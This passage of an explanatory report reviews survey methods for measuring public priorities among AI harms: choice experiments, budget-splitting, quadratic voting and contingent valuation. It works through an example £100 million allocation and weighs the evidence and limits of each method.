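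The sizes of these groups are uncertain. Before the analysis, Kieslich and colleagues removed 104 people who had given all eight systems the same rating. That is reasonable for comparing principles, but some of them were presumably indifferent. Counting them all as indifferent would raise that group from 24% to about 31%. The model also estimated eight numbers for each person (a baseline and a value for each principle) from only eight ratings. It could therefore fit any set of answers perfectly, including careless ones, so some of the differences between groups may be noise. The researchers chose five groups partly for convenience, since one of their tests supported either five or 11.

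### Job losses against privacy and fairness

*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) came closer to comparing one AI harm with another. In the 2019 experiment, 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair the government should prohibit. The algorithms differed in seven ways, including whether they put people like the respondent at risk of unemployment, created jobs, gathered data without consent or discriminated.

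The next table shows how many percentage points some of these features added to or took away from the chance that people would prohibit an algorithm. An asterisk again marks effects that are not significant at the 5% level. The Indian figure for unemployment is for a "somewhat high" risk.

| Feature | Germany | United Kingdom | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
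| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7* |
| Gathers data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3* | +9* | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4* | +2* |

An algorithm that destroys jobs may also be unfair to the people who lose them, so before Ehret's experiment it was unclear whether people objected to AI for economic or ethical reasons. Ehret varied the economic and ethical features of algorithms independently and found that both mattered. Germans were more inclined to prohibit an algorithm for gathering data without consent than for putting them at high risk of unemployment, while the reverse was true in Chile.

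This compares two of the harms on the official's list, job loss and something close to surveillance. But the survey described the levels in words, and a "high" risk of unemployment could mean 5% to one person and 50% to another. If the survey had specified 50%, Germans might have objected to unemployment more than to the loss of privacy. Respondents also had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, even if they would have allowed both, but Ehret's separate approval ratings gave similar results.

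Ehret also predicted how people would judge whole packages of features. German respondents were more likely than average to prohibit an algorithm with bad ethical features even if it created jobs and posed no risk of unemployment. The British result was similar but less certain. Ehret concludes that ethical harms vastly outweigh economic benefits. However, the package combined four ethical faults with only two favorable economic features. The faults were taking data without consent, discriminating, weighing people against money, and being impossible to understand. In Germany, the first two faults together add 39 points, while moving from the worst economic outcome to the best takes away about 28. A typical economic feature and a typical ethical one had effects of similar size.

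The three international experiments suggest that people in Western countries put more weight on AI's safety and ethics than people in China do. Lundgren and Tallberg found a much stronger preference for safety in Germany and the United Kingdom than in China and India. Among Carroll and colleagues' respondents, Australians gave far more weight than the Chinese to privacy and avoiding harm. Ehret's German and British respondents reacted more strongly than the Chinese and Indian ones to most ethical faults. But countries differed less in how they reacted to unemployment. Chinese respondents may have been thinking of harms other than job loss when they read the word "safety", so their weak preference for it doesn't show that they don't mind what AI does to them.

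The pattern is tentative. Ehret had fewer than 200 respondents per country on average, and the Indian respondents were mostly young, urban, educated men. Carroll and colleagues used a different online panel for their Chinese respondents, who were almost ten years younger than the Americans on average.

### Pricing safeguards in mistakes

Bogiatzis-Gibbons's planned experiment on software for social workers would give respondents numbers for two kinds of mistake. Its registry entry, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (Gibbons, 2025), lists 10 at-risk children in every 100 whom social workers miss without the software, and 10 safe children whom they investigate needlessly. Each program in the experiment would prevent 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 mistakes of each kind.

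The programs would also differ in their safeguards. Information about how a program works might be public and easy to understand, public but hard to follow without an expert, or secret. The program might only recommend a decision, or it might make a preliminary one that stands unless a social worker overrides it.

The researcher could then express the value of a safeguard in mistakes instead of pounds. Suppose preventing one missed child raises V by 0.2, preventing one needless investigation raises it by 0.1, and making clear information public instead of keeping it secret raises it by 0.3. People would then accept social workers missing another 1.5 at-risk children per 100, or making three more needless investigations, in return for clear public information. The same coefficients imply that people consider one missed child as bad as two needless investigations.

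The plan was to survey 2,211 British adults in July and August 2025. The registry entry lists no results.

### Whether trade-offs change what people call important

Choice experiments might also change the opinions they measure. Someone who rates privacy, safety and efficiency all "very important" may revise those ratings after having to sacrifice one of them. An and Zhu (2026), in *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, registered an experiment that would test this with AI systems for managing traffic.

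The plan is for 2,000 people to rate, from 1 to 9, the importance of efficient traffic, safe traffic and the privacy of personal data. Then 1,800 of them, randomly selected, will make two choices between systems that differ in all three respects, while the other 200 read a neutral description of such systems. Everyone will then rate the three goals again. If the ratings change more among those who made the choices, the likely reason is that they had to face a trade-off.

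If the ratings changed, the official would have a reason to distrust importance ratings from people who have never considered what they would give up for their priorities, but would not know which set of ratings was better. People might lower their rating of privacy because they had thought harder about it, or because they wanted to appear consistent with a choice they had just made. The small comparison group also makes small effects hard to detect. If individual ratings typically change by about two points between the two occasions, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.3 points between the groups' averages.

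The experiment is due to run until 31 December 2026, and its registry entry lists no results either.

### What respondents have had to trade

Most choice experiments on AI have asked people to trade one policy feature for another, or one principle for another. Other research on trade-offs often compares AI's risks with its benefits, as *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* does for legal work. These comparisons help legislators draft laws and companies design products, but researchers have seldom asked the public to trade one AI harm for another in stated amounts. Ehret compared unemployment with the loss of privacy but described both in words. The social care experiment used numbers for two harms, but both were mistakes within a single public service. To get an exchange rate between job loss and surveillance, the official would have to compare different kinds of harm, as Ehret did, and put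 numbers on them, as the social care experiment did. For example, a survey could ask people to choose between 10,000 fewer job losses and 500,000 fewer people under AI surveillance, and vary both figures.

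## Asking people to divide a budget

The official has to divide £100 million, so the most direct approach is to ask members of the public to do the same. In the three main methods, respondents divide 100 points, choose projects under a spending cap, or use credits to cast votes, with each additional vote requiring more credits than the last.

### Points and projects

Dividing points takes one question. Ruth gets 100 points to share among the five harms according to how much each matters to her, and the survey software requires her answers to add up to 100 before she can continue. She gives 40 points to loss of control, 25 to attacks, 20 to job loss, 10 to fraud and 5 to surveillance. If she wants to give fraud more, she has to take points from another harm.

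The wording determines what the points mean. If the official asks Ruth to divide £100 million instead, she also has to consider what the money would achieve. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also divided 100 points, but to express their uncertainty about how severe each risk would be. They spread the points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

Participatory value evaluation, which Niek Mouter and colleagues developed in the Netherlands, gives respondents more information. As TU Delft describes it, the method puts citizens in the government's seat. They see the decision, the effects of each option and any limit on the budget. They then recommend what to do and explain why. The official could offer Ruth these invented projects:

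| Harm | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | £40 million | Chance this decade falls from 20 in 1,000 to 18 in 1,000 |
| Cyber or biological attacks | £40 million | Chance of a major attack each year falls from 5% to 4% |
| Job loss | £30 million | 2,500 fewer job losses a year |
| Fraud and deepfakes | £20 million | 60,000 fewer frauds a year |
| Surveillance | £20 million | 500,000 fewer people under AI surveillance |

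The projects cost £150 million in total, so Ruth can't fund them all. She chooses the ones on loss of control, attacks and fraud, which use up the £100 million.

This shows that she prefers her package to any other she could afford. It doesn't show that she prefers the fraud project to the jobs project, because the first two projects left her only £20 million and the jobs project costs £30 million. Researchers therefore vary the costs and effects between respondents, as in a choice experiment, to estimate how much of one effect people would give up for another.

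### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, *n* votes on one item cost *n*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. With 100 credits, Ruth might vote like this:

| Harm | Points | Quadratic votes | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 40 | 7 | 49 |
| Cyber or biological attacks | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Job loss | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Fraud and deepfakes | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Surveillance | 5 | 1 | 1 |
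| Total | 100 | 19 | 95 |

An eighth vote on loss of control would have made her votes exactly proportional to her points, but it takes 15 credits and she has only five left.

The rising price is meant to discourage exaggeration. If every vote cost one credit, and Ruth wanted as much influence as possible over the result, she would put all 100 credits on loss of control, because votes there are worth most to her. Under quadratic voting, the *n*th vote on an item costs 2*n* − 1 credits, so spending all 100 on one item buys only ten votes. Ruth instead buys votes on each item until the next one isn't worth its price. If a vote on loss of control is worth twice as much to her as a vote on job loss, she buys about twice as many. But the argument assumes that people understand the prices and think every vote is equally likely to affect the result.

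The official should count votes, not credits. Loss of control received 37% of Ruth's votes but 52% of the credits she spent. Votes also don't convert automatically into pounds.

*Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024) tested quadratic voting with 114 American internet users. Participants discussed how an AI model should interpret a video of a 2020 presidential debate, then voted on ways to improve the model. Some used quadratic voting, while others could divide their voting tokens as they liked. The voting method affected the outcome, and quadratic voting strengthened participants' sense of political equality. The experiment also varied whether everyone had equal voting power, which left an average of fewer than 30 people in each of its four conditions. Participants voted only on one model's behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how people would vote on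 competing harms.

### Why a share is not a weight

It is tempting to read a budget share as a measure of importance, but someone who divides money sensibly also considers what it can achieve. Let *w* be a harm's weight, meaning how much it matters to Ruth. Let *a* be the effectiveness of spending on it, and *x* the sum spent. Suppose that the benefit of the spending is *w* · *a* · ln(*x*). The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so the tenth million pounds does less good than the second. Ruth wants to make

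sum of *w* · *a* · ln(*x*) over the five harms

as large as possible, with the five sums adding up to £100 million.

One more pound spent on a harm adds a benefit of *w* · *a* / *x*. If this figure is higher for fraud than for surveillance, Ruth can do better by moving a pound from surveillance to fraud. She has found the best division when the figure is the same for every harm. If we call that common figure *k*, then *x* = *w* · *a* / *k*, so the best sum for each harm is proportional to *w* times *a*:

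*x* = £100 million × (*w* · *a*) / (sum of *w* · *a* over the five harms)

Suppose Ruth's points are her weights, and that she has these beliefs about effectiveness:

| Harm | Weight (*w*) | Effectiveness (*a*) | *w* × *a* | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 40 | 1 | 40 | 20% |
| Cyber or biological attacks | 25 | 2 | 50 | 25% |
| Job loss | 20 | 2 | 40 | 20% |
| Fraud and deepfakes | 10 | 5 | 50 | 25% |
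| Surveillance | 5 | 4 | 20 | 10% |

Ruth cares four times as much about loss of control as about fraud, but she would spend less on it because she thinks money is five times as effective against fraud. If she came to believe that no programme could make loss of control less likely, she should spend nothing on it, however terrible she thought it would be. Other respondents should likewise allocate little to a harm they consider grave but think money can't reduce.

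A share therefore measures only the product of *w* and *a*. Ruth gives loss of control 20% because she thinks it is very serious and hard to prevent, but someone else might give it the same share because he thinks it is less serious and easier to prevent. If the official treated both shares as weights and multiplied them by experts' estimates of effectiveness, effectiveness would count twice.

The formula also depends on how quickly returns fall as spending rises. If the benefit rose with the square root of spending, the best share would be proportional to the square of *w* × *a*, and Ruth would give surveillance about 5% instead of 10%. A participatory value evaluation reduces these problems by telling people what each project would achieve, though they may not believe it.

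### Floods, nature and a motorway

The first participatory value evaluation concerned flood protection along the Waal, a Dutch river. Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2021), in *Participatory value evaluation for the evaluation of flood protection schemes*, asked 2,900 people to advise the Dutch government on spending €700 million. At each of four places, respondents had to choose between strengthening the dikes and combining stronger dikes with more room for the river to flood safely. The combined project cost more but could improve nature and recreation. Both projects met the same safety standard.

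Respondents could also fund any of six other projects, including road improvements and extra flood protection elsewhere. Any money left over went to the ministry's budget for the following year. Each person made one set of choices, and the costs and effects varied between respondents within ranges officials supplied.

At each of the four places, most people chose the combined project. About 39% of those with a fixed budget chose it at all four, while 7% chose only stronger dikes every time. Mouter and colleagues also estimated the probability that each project would be better for society than saving the money for the next year. The probability was 86% for one of the combined projects and 31% for widening the A2 motorway, which cost between €205 million and €305 million. Officials at the ministry said it was useful to learn which projects people would give up for the more expensive flood schemes.

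In the study, 1,045 of the respondents could also change the size of the budget, with every €8 million raising or lowering tax by €1 per household. About three-quarters of those who made their own choices left the budget unchanged. Many said the government must have had a good reason for setting it at that level. The average recommendation was €688 million, barely below the starting figure. If the official asked whether £100 million was the right amount to spend on AI harms, many people might likewise accept it because the government had suggested it.

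Respondents could delegate their choice to one of three experts. Of those with a fixed budget, 14% did so, as did 21% of those who could change the budget. The survey company paid people less if they delegated, so more might have done so for equal pay. Offering this option in a survey about AI harms, whose effects are harder to picture, could prevent some careless answers. But the main analysis replaced each delegated choice with the expert's, so the official would also have to report the results without the experts' choices.

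Of the respondents, 79% agreed that they were convinced of their choices, and 61% that the experiment was realistic. Some objected that they didn't know how the ministry had selected the projects, or thought that such complex decisions belonged to experts. People also considered things the survey hadn't described. For example, some backed a road project in the north because they felt politicians neglected that part of the country. The researchers therefore included a value for each project in their model, separate from its listed effects.

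The method has since spread to other subjects. According to Participedia, the Dutch municipality of Sint-Michielsgestel used it in 2025 to consult residents about migration and asylum.

### Equal splits and arbitrary lists

Someone who has no idea how to divide £100 million among five harms can give each £20 million. An equal split may also be sincere, as equal ratings can be. Either way, the result depends on how the official has divided up the list of harms.

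Suppose everyone splits the money equally among the listed items. "Cyber or biological attacks" is one of five items, so it gets 20%. If the official lists cyberattacks and biological attacks separately, there are six items with about 17% each, and the two kinds of attack together get 33%. Separating them moves more than £13 million to attacks without any change in people's views.

In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) called this effect partition dependence and showed that it occurs when people divide money among beneficiaries. It matters even when people don't split the money exactly equally. If Ruth would ideally give attacks 25% but moves halfway towards an equal split, attacks get 22.5% on the list of five and about 29% on the list of six.

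In one of the experiments by Fox and colleagues, graduate students divided university financial aid among families in different income brackets, and their allocations depended on how the researchers had drawn the brackets. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* (Xing, Williams and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to replicate this. It reports that the effect remained strong even when participants saw both ways of drawing the brackets, and that it also affected people who said aid should depend on need. This is worrying for the official, because need is a much clearer guide to dividing aid than anything respondents have for dividing money among AI harms.

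Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear evidence of partition dependence in three experiments, with 300 people in total, in which participants chose sweets grouped into several bowls. They were testing one of Fox and colleagues' experimental designs and didn't dispute that the effect exists. Choosing sweets is also more familiar than dividing public money, and people may already know which sweets they like.

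How a list groups the risks always affects how people divide the budget. If the official combined attacks, fraud and surveillance into "misuse", an equal split would raise loss of control from 20% to 33% and cut the combined share of the three misuse harms from 60% to 33%. The best precaution is to randomly assign respondents to different lists. If attacks get about the same total share whether they appear as one item or two, the official can be more confident that the answers reflect people's priorities.

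People also spread real money when they have a reason not to. For *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving*, Null asked more than 200 donors to divide a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities. Most gave to more than one development charity, even though the charities had similar aims and gifts to some were matched at higher rates. A single gift is usually too small for its last dollar to do much less good than its first, so donors who wanted to do the most good would have favoured the charity with the highest matching rate. Spreading makes more sense for £100 million, which is enough to use up the best opportunities for reducing a harm. But respondents may spread the money out of habit, and the official can't tell from their answers whether they did.

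### Rounding, costs and current spending

Respondents like round numbers, and all of Ruth's allocations are multiples of five. Rounding distorts the smallest shares most. Someone who would ideally give fraud 4 points and surveillance 2 may write 5 for both, which hides a twofold difference.

Few respondents know what it costs to reduce a harm. Stating the costs helps, but people may not use them when the list is long. Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, note that voters give little attention to cost when they face dozens or hundreds of proposals. Many cities that let residents vote on local spending fund the most popular projects until the money runs out, so one expensive project can displace several cheaper ones with nearly as many votes.

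Yang and Scheurer tested an alternative in the Swiss city of Winterthur, where 38 residents divided CHF 378,901 among 43 of 121 proposals for cultural projects. The system gave virtual money to individual residents and to groups that judged the proposals against aims the residents had agreed on. It funded a project only if its supporters could jointly afford it, so expensive projects needed more support than cheap ones.

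What the government already spends matters too. Suppose it spends £40 million a year on fraud and nothing on the other four harms, and the official's £100 million is extra. Ruth wants fraud to get 25% of the total £140 million, or £35 million. The government already spends more than that, so she would want none of the new money to go to fraud. If she doesn't know about the existing programme, she will give fraud £25 million. Few people may adjust for existing spending even when they could. In Friedman's survey of threats to life, the priorities for total spending were almost the same as those for an extra $1 billion.

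### When choices and reasons conflict

A division of points doesn't show why someone chose it. Omar might put 40 points on surveillance and explain that he is afraid of hackers stealing the data. In that case, better cybersecurity might do more for him than limits on surveillance.

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) studied such conflicts with data from a participatory value evaluation in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. In the spring of 2020, 1,376 people divided 100 points among six options for energy policy. On average, they gave 29 points to having the municipality take the lead, 22 to having residents act for themselves, and 9 to leaving it to the market. Of these people, 876 also gave written reasons, and annotators recorded which values each reason mentioned, such as cost-effectiveness,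 leadership or self-determination.

People's points and their written reasons suggested different priorities. Liscio and colleagues first inferred people's values from their points, counting an option as reflecting a value if at least 20 of the written reasons connected the two. This put cost-effectiveness first for everyone, however they divided their points, because all six options counted as reflecting it. When the researchers used only the written reasons, leadership came first on average.

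They then asked two evaluators to read people's choices and reasons and judge which of two values mattered more to each person. A method that combined points and reasons, and favoured the reasons when the two conflicted, matched these judgments 2.64 times as often as the points alone did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the figure covers only comparisons on which the evaluators agreed, which were 122 of the 269 that both had judged. The points-only method was also a weak baseline, since it gave everyone the same top value. Using the reasons alone worked almost as well as the combined method, so the points added little.

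The researchers also designed a system that would ask people about the largest conflicts first, to check whether it had interpreted their reasons correctly. In a simulation with the existing answers, this worked no better than choosing people at random. The official could still ask people to explain each allocation in a sentence and look for cases like Omar's.

### Budgets for AI safety

No published survey seems to have asked the public to divide money among competing AI risks, or between AI safety and other public services. Polls usually ask a broader question. In a Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. *Expert Survey* (2025) aimed to guide funders, but it asked specialists which research would most reduce severe harm from AI.

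The study by Anthis and colleagues remains the closest, although each of its budgets covered only one topic. Its economic budget shows how hard the answers are to interpret. The four priorities were growth, laws to protect human jobs, higher taxes on AI companies and a universal basic income. A basic income would cost a great deal and a tax would raise money, so it is unclear what giving each of them 25% of a budget would mean. Participants may have treated the percentages as points for importance. The official's list has a milder version of this problem. A law could limit government surveillance at little cost, so someone who gives surveillance £2 million may consider that enough.

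The researchers also worded the priorities partly so that simulated people would divide the budget fairly evenly among them. This made the discussions livelier, but it makes the average shares a poor measure of what the public cares about most.

Participants' allocations moved by 15.4 percentage points on average after they joined a discussion with AI agents, and by 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. People may have learned something or yielded to the group. No one answered twice without a discussion or an interview in between, so some of the movement might have happened anyway.

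### Answers in pounds

Despite these faults, a budget task is the only one of the official's methods that gives answers in the units of the decision. If a respondent gives fraud £25 million, the official can compare that with the current budget and see who would have to lose money to pay for it.

Average budgets are also easier to defend than average importance labels. If 1,000 people each controlled £100,000 of the £100 million and spent it in the proportions they proposed, their combined spending would equal the average of their proposed budgets. Everyone therefore has an equal say over the money. An average of importance labels has no such meaning. An average budget can still hide disagreement, as average ratings do.

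People who expect the official to use the average have a reason to exaggerate. Ruth could put all £100 million on loss of control to offset people who want to spend nothing on it. In a national sample, one person's exaggeration would hardly matter, but an organised campaign might. Anthis and colleagues tested exaggeration in almost 6,000 simulated discussions. Agents that exaggerated the preferences of the people they represented had more influence on the group's budget than agents that gave no numbers, but less than those that stated the preferences accurately. Exaggeration may work better in a survey, because respondents can't challenge each other's extreme figures.

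When people simply divide a sum of money, their answers apply only to that sum and to what they assumed it would buy. In a participatory value evaluation, researchers estimate how much people value each effect, so they can also find the best package for another budget or set of forecasts. When Mouter and colleagues assumed that the combined flood projects would do very little for nature and recreation, the Oosterhout project dropped out of the best package. The official could likewise recalculate the best package if analysts halved their estimate of the frauds a programme would prevent.

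## Contingent valuation: what people would pay for less risk

A budget task starts from a sum the official has already chosen. To find out whether households would pay more tax for more protection, the official could use contingent valuation, a survey that describes a programme and asks whether the respondent would pay a stated amount for it. Economists developed the method for things that nobody sells, especially in the natural world. Someone may value a beach she will never visit, and ticket sales would not reflect that value. Ruth may likewise want less surveillance of people she will never meet. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) dates the first contingent valuation survey to 1963 and reports that researchers had produced at least 7,500 studies of this and related kinds by 2011.

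### From votes to a price

Suppose the official wants to value a programme that would cut AI frauds from 100,000 to 60,000 a year. The survey describes the frauds, what the government already does about them and how the programme would work. It then names a payment vehicle (the way people would pay), such as a yearly addition to each household's income tax. A voluntary donation would be a poor vehicle, because people could promise one to get the programme started and then leave others to pay. Finally, respondents vote on the programme. If a majority says yes, it goes ahead and every household pays.

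Each respondent sees one price, which the researcher picks at random from a short list. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), written by an expert panel for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), advises against asking people for the most they would pay. The panel reasoned that people almost never have to put a price on a public good, so trivial details of the survey can sway their answers. People can also name a huge sum to make a point, without having to pay it. When respondents instead vote yes or no on a fixed price, they have no strategic reason to misstate whether they would pay it.

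The researcher then fits a curve to the votes:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · price)))

This is the logit formula again, for a choice between the programme and current policy. The programme adds *a* to V, and each pound of tax takes away *b*. Suppose the estimates are a = 2 and b = 0.04:

| Yearly price | a − b · price | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 1.6 | 83% |
| £25 | 1 | 73% |
| £50 | 0 | 50% |
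| £75 | −1 | 27% |
| £100 | −2 | 12% |

Half the respondents vote yes when a − b · price is zero, so the median willingness to pay is

a / b = 2 / 0.04 = £50 a year

The median is the highest tax that could win a referendum. To compare the programme's total benefit with its total cost, the official needs the mean. If nobody places a negative value on the programme, the mean here is about £53, or roughly £1.5 billion a year across Britain's 28 million households. When many people still say yes at the highest price on the list, as often happens in real data, the mean depends on how much more the researcher assumes they would pay. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that even the random assignment of prices to respondents can affect the result. A sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on a single yes-or-no question, but splitting the sample among five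 prices raises the margin at each price to about 7 points.

### Insensitivity to scope

People should usually pay more for a larger reduction in harm. In 1992 Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay for measures to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. One group heard that the measures would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. On average, people were willing to pay as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

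If people answered questions about AI in this way, the official could produce almost any exchange rate. Suppose the median household would pay the same £50 to prevent 40,000 frauds, 4,000 frauds or 1,000 job losses. One job loss would then be equivalent to 40 frauds if the official used the answer about 40,000 frauds, but to four if the official used the answer about 4,000.

Arrow and colleagues point out a flaw in the bird study. The survey described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so respondents may have thought both losses were negligible. The panel also accepted that people may value each additional bird less, but found it hard to believe that saving the first 2,000 could be worth a good deal and saving the next 198,000 worth nothing.

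Declining value is an even weaker explanation when the survey offers a smaller chance of dying. Cutting the risk from 20 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000 removes five times as much risk as cutting it to 18 in 1,000, so it should be worth about five times as much to Ruth, provided that the amounts she would pay are small compared with her income.

The usual safeguard is a scope test, which compares what separate groups would pay for risk reductions of different sizes. Arrow and colleagues rejected the easier option of asking each person about several sizes, since respondents would notice the pattern and raise their answers to look consistent. Johnston and colleagues consider it largely established that contingent valuation can detect differences in scope. But a survey can pass the test even if answers barely change with the size of the reduction. If people would pay £50 for one reduction and £55 for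 another five times as large, a big enough sample would confirm that they value the larger one more, but the official's exchange rate would still depend mainly on which reduction the survey described.

### Why five prices can't be added up

A closely related problem is embedding, in which people offer much the same sum for a part as for the whole. A 1986 study by Kahneman found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up the lakes in one region. Kahneman and Knetsch later asked people in Vancouver about rescue equipment and trained staff, which were presented as part of disaster preparation, itself part of a broad set of environmental services. People asked only about the equipment and staff offered a substantial sum, but those who had first valued the broader goods assigned far less to them. Kahneman and Knetsch suggested that people were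 paying for the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause, often called a warm glow.

This is a serious obstacle to valuing the official's five harms separately. Suppose five groups each consider a programme against a different harm, and the median household in every group would pay £50, for a total of £250. A sixth group considers a single programme that combines all five, and its median household would pay £70. The official can't justify charging each household £250 for the combined programme when the median household would vote against anything above £70.

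The two figures could differ even if everyone answered carefully. Each of the first five groups imagined paying for one programme, with the rest of the household's money still available. As Arrow and colleagues observe, a household that would pay even $5 to prevent each possible kind of environmental damage could spend much of its income. AI programmes may also overlap. Securing bank accounts against hackers would reduce both fraud and cyberattacks, so separate surveys would count the same protection twice.

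A warm glow would distort comparisons between harms as well as the total. If it adds £40 to every answer, a programme worth £10 appears to be worth £50 and one worth £20 appears to be worth £60. The second is worth twice as much as the first but appears to be worth only a fifth more. Asking one group about all five programmes in turn wouldn't solve this, because whichever came first would tend to attract the most money. The official would do better to ask for one price for the whole package and use a choice experiment to compare its parts.

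People may also be pricing the means rather than the reduction in harm. *The value of safety or the value of the good?* (Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Sweden by asking about eight ways to protect vulnerable road users, some framed as public goods and some as private ones. A programme that scanned everyone's messages for AI fraud might attract far fewer votes than one that trained bank staff, even if both prevented 40,000 frauds.

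### Hypothetical and real payments

Survey respondents don't have to pay what they promise, and they tend to promise more than they would pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. Arrow and colleagues describe several early experiments. In Norway, Seip and Strand asked people what they would pay to join an environmental organisation, then gave some of them the chance to join. The stated amounts were significantly higher than the real ones. In Montana, Duffield and Patterson asked one group whether it would contribute to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawned, and asked another group for the money. More people agreed when the contribution was hypothetical, but the contributions were of similar size. The bias seems to have mostly affected whether people said yes, which is what a referendum question records.

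People overstate their demand for familiar goods too. Diamond and colleagues reanalysed a survey about strawberries and found that it overestimated how many people would buy at each price, by as much as 50%.

For AI products, researchers can make the payments real. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked participants the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants, then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least the cost of providing that assistant could buy access at that cost. Bidding lower could not reduce the price, so participants did best by stating their true maximum. The official cannot use this design because nobody can sell Ruth a private reduction in the chance of losing control of AI. Researchers can instead check surveys against binding votes on similar taxes.

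The official can still make the survey feel less hypothetical. Johnston and colleagues stress consequentiality, which means respondents believe that their answers might affect the decision and that they would have to pay if the programme went ahead. A government department could truthfully tell people both things, which a university team might struggle to do.

Hypothetical bias distorts comparisons less than totals. According to Arrow and colleagues, market researchers have found that surveys estimate relative demand better than absolute demand. If people overstate what they would pay for every AI programme by half, the ratios between programmes are still correct, though all the sums are too high. But people may overstate more for some programmes than for others. They may feel more pressure to support a programme that protects children from deepfakes than one that protects government computers.

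### Protest votes

Respondents may vote no because they don't think the programme is worth the price or because they object to the question. The NOAA panel listed several reasons for objecting, including a dislike of all taxes, a belief that the plan shares the burden unfairly and a view that somebody else should pay. In surveys about oil spills, that was the oil industry, and in a survey about AI harms it would be the AI companies.

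Suppose 200 people vote on a programme priced at £50, and 100 vote no. When the researcher asks why, 30 of them say that AI companies should pay. Counting those 30 as opponents gives the programme 50% support. Leaving them out raises support to 59% and pushes the median willingness to pay above £50, but this assumes that those 30 value the programme about as much as everyone else does. Arrow and colleagues also warn that dropping too many awkward answers can leave a sample of unusually interested and well-instructed people.

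Changing the payment vehicle may work better. The official could describe a levy on AI companies, which they would pass on through higher prices that cost the average household £50 a year. Some respondents would accept this but reject a tax of the same amount. Others might vote for the levy mainly to punish the companies, so the researcher also has to ask why people voted yes.

People who expect the programme to fail are harder to classify, since, as in a budget task, they may still care about the harm.

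### Whether the method is good enough to use

The argument over contingent valuation became heated after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. American law allowed the government to claim damages for the loss of nature that people valued but never used, and only surveys could estimate that loss. Exxon's consultants gathered evidence that such estimates were unreliable. NOAA, which had to write rules for future claims, asked the panel to decide whether the estimates were reliable.

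The panel set demanding conditions. Researchers should draw a random sample, interview people in person if possible, describe the programme accurately and frame the question as a referendum. Just before the vote, they should remind respondents of similar resources that remain undamaged. They should offer a "no answer" option, ask people to explain their votes and prefer whichever design gives the lower value. The panel would judge a survey unreliable if it had any of these faults:

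- Many people refused to take part or to answer the main question.
- Their answers responded too little to the size of the damage.
- They did not understand the task.
- They did not believe what the survey told them about nature's full recovery.
- They did not explain their votes by reference to the programme's cost or value.

The panel thought estimates from surveys that met the conditions were reliable enough for courts to use as a starting point in assessing damages. The endorsement was limited, because both sides could still argue about the final sum.

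Two decades later, the economist Jerry Hausman wrote in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that the method was hopeless. He pointed to hypothetical bias, problems of embedding and scope, and the large gap between what people would pay for something and what they would demand to give it up. He believed that respondents often had no settled preferences and made up their answers on the spot. In the same issue, Richard Carson defended well-designed surveys as a practical way to find out what the public would trade for a clearly described public good. His strongest point is that the alternative, leaving an unpriced harm out of a cost-benefit calculation, amounts to valuing it at zero.

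The gap between what people would pay to avoid a risk and what they would demand to accept it matters for the official's list. A household might pay £20 a year to stop AI surveillance of its street but demand £200 to allow it. The relevant figure depends on whether people have a right not to be watched. The NOAA panel preferred willingness to pay partly because people exaggerate the compensation they need. In a 1979 experiment with goose-hunting permits, which Johnston and colleagues describe, hunters' stated selling prices were about 60% too high.

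Johnston and colleagues updated the panel's advice in 2017. They kept the referendum format but observed that researchers never widely adopted personal interviews and that the panel could not have considered internet surveys. They noted that some oddities in survey answers also occur in real markets, where economists usually trust the data.

| Objection | What good design can do | What is left |
|---|---|---|
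| People name huge sums to make a point | Ask for a vote on a fixed price | Some people say yes because it seems the right answer |
| People forget what else they could buy | Remind them just before they vote | They may ignore the reminder |
| No votes may be protests | Ask for reasons and try another payment vehicle | Researchers still have to decide which votes to count |
| People ignore the size of the benefit | State it clearly and compare separate groups | Willingness to pay may rise too little |
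| Separate values add up to too much | Ask about the whole package | There is no price for each part |
| Nobody really pays | Tell people how the government will use the result | Few real payments exist to check against |

Good survey design deals fairly well with exaggeration and protests. It helps less with size and adding up, and a comparison of AI harms depends on both. Carson's point about the implicit zero is a good reason to run a survey, but it doesn't make a survey precise enough to set five budgets.

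### Surveys close to AI risk

No contingent valuation survey appears to have measured what people would pay to reduce a risk from AI. The closest ones measured what people would pay for an AI service or for protection from a similar harm.

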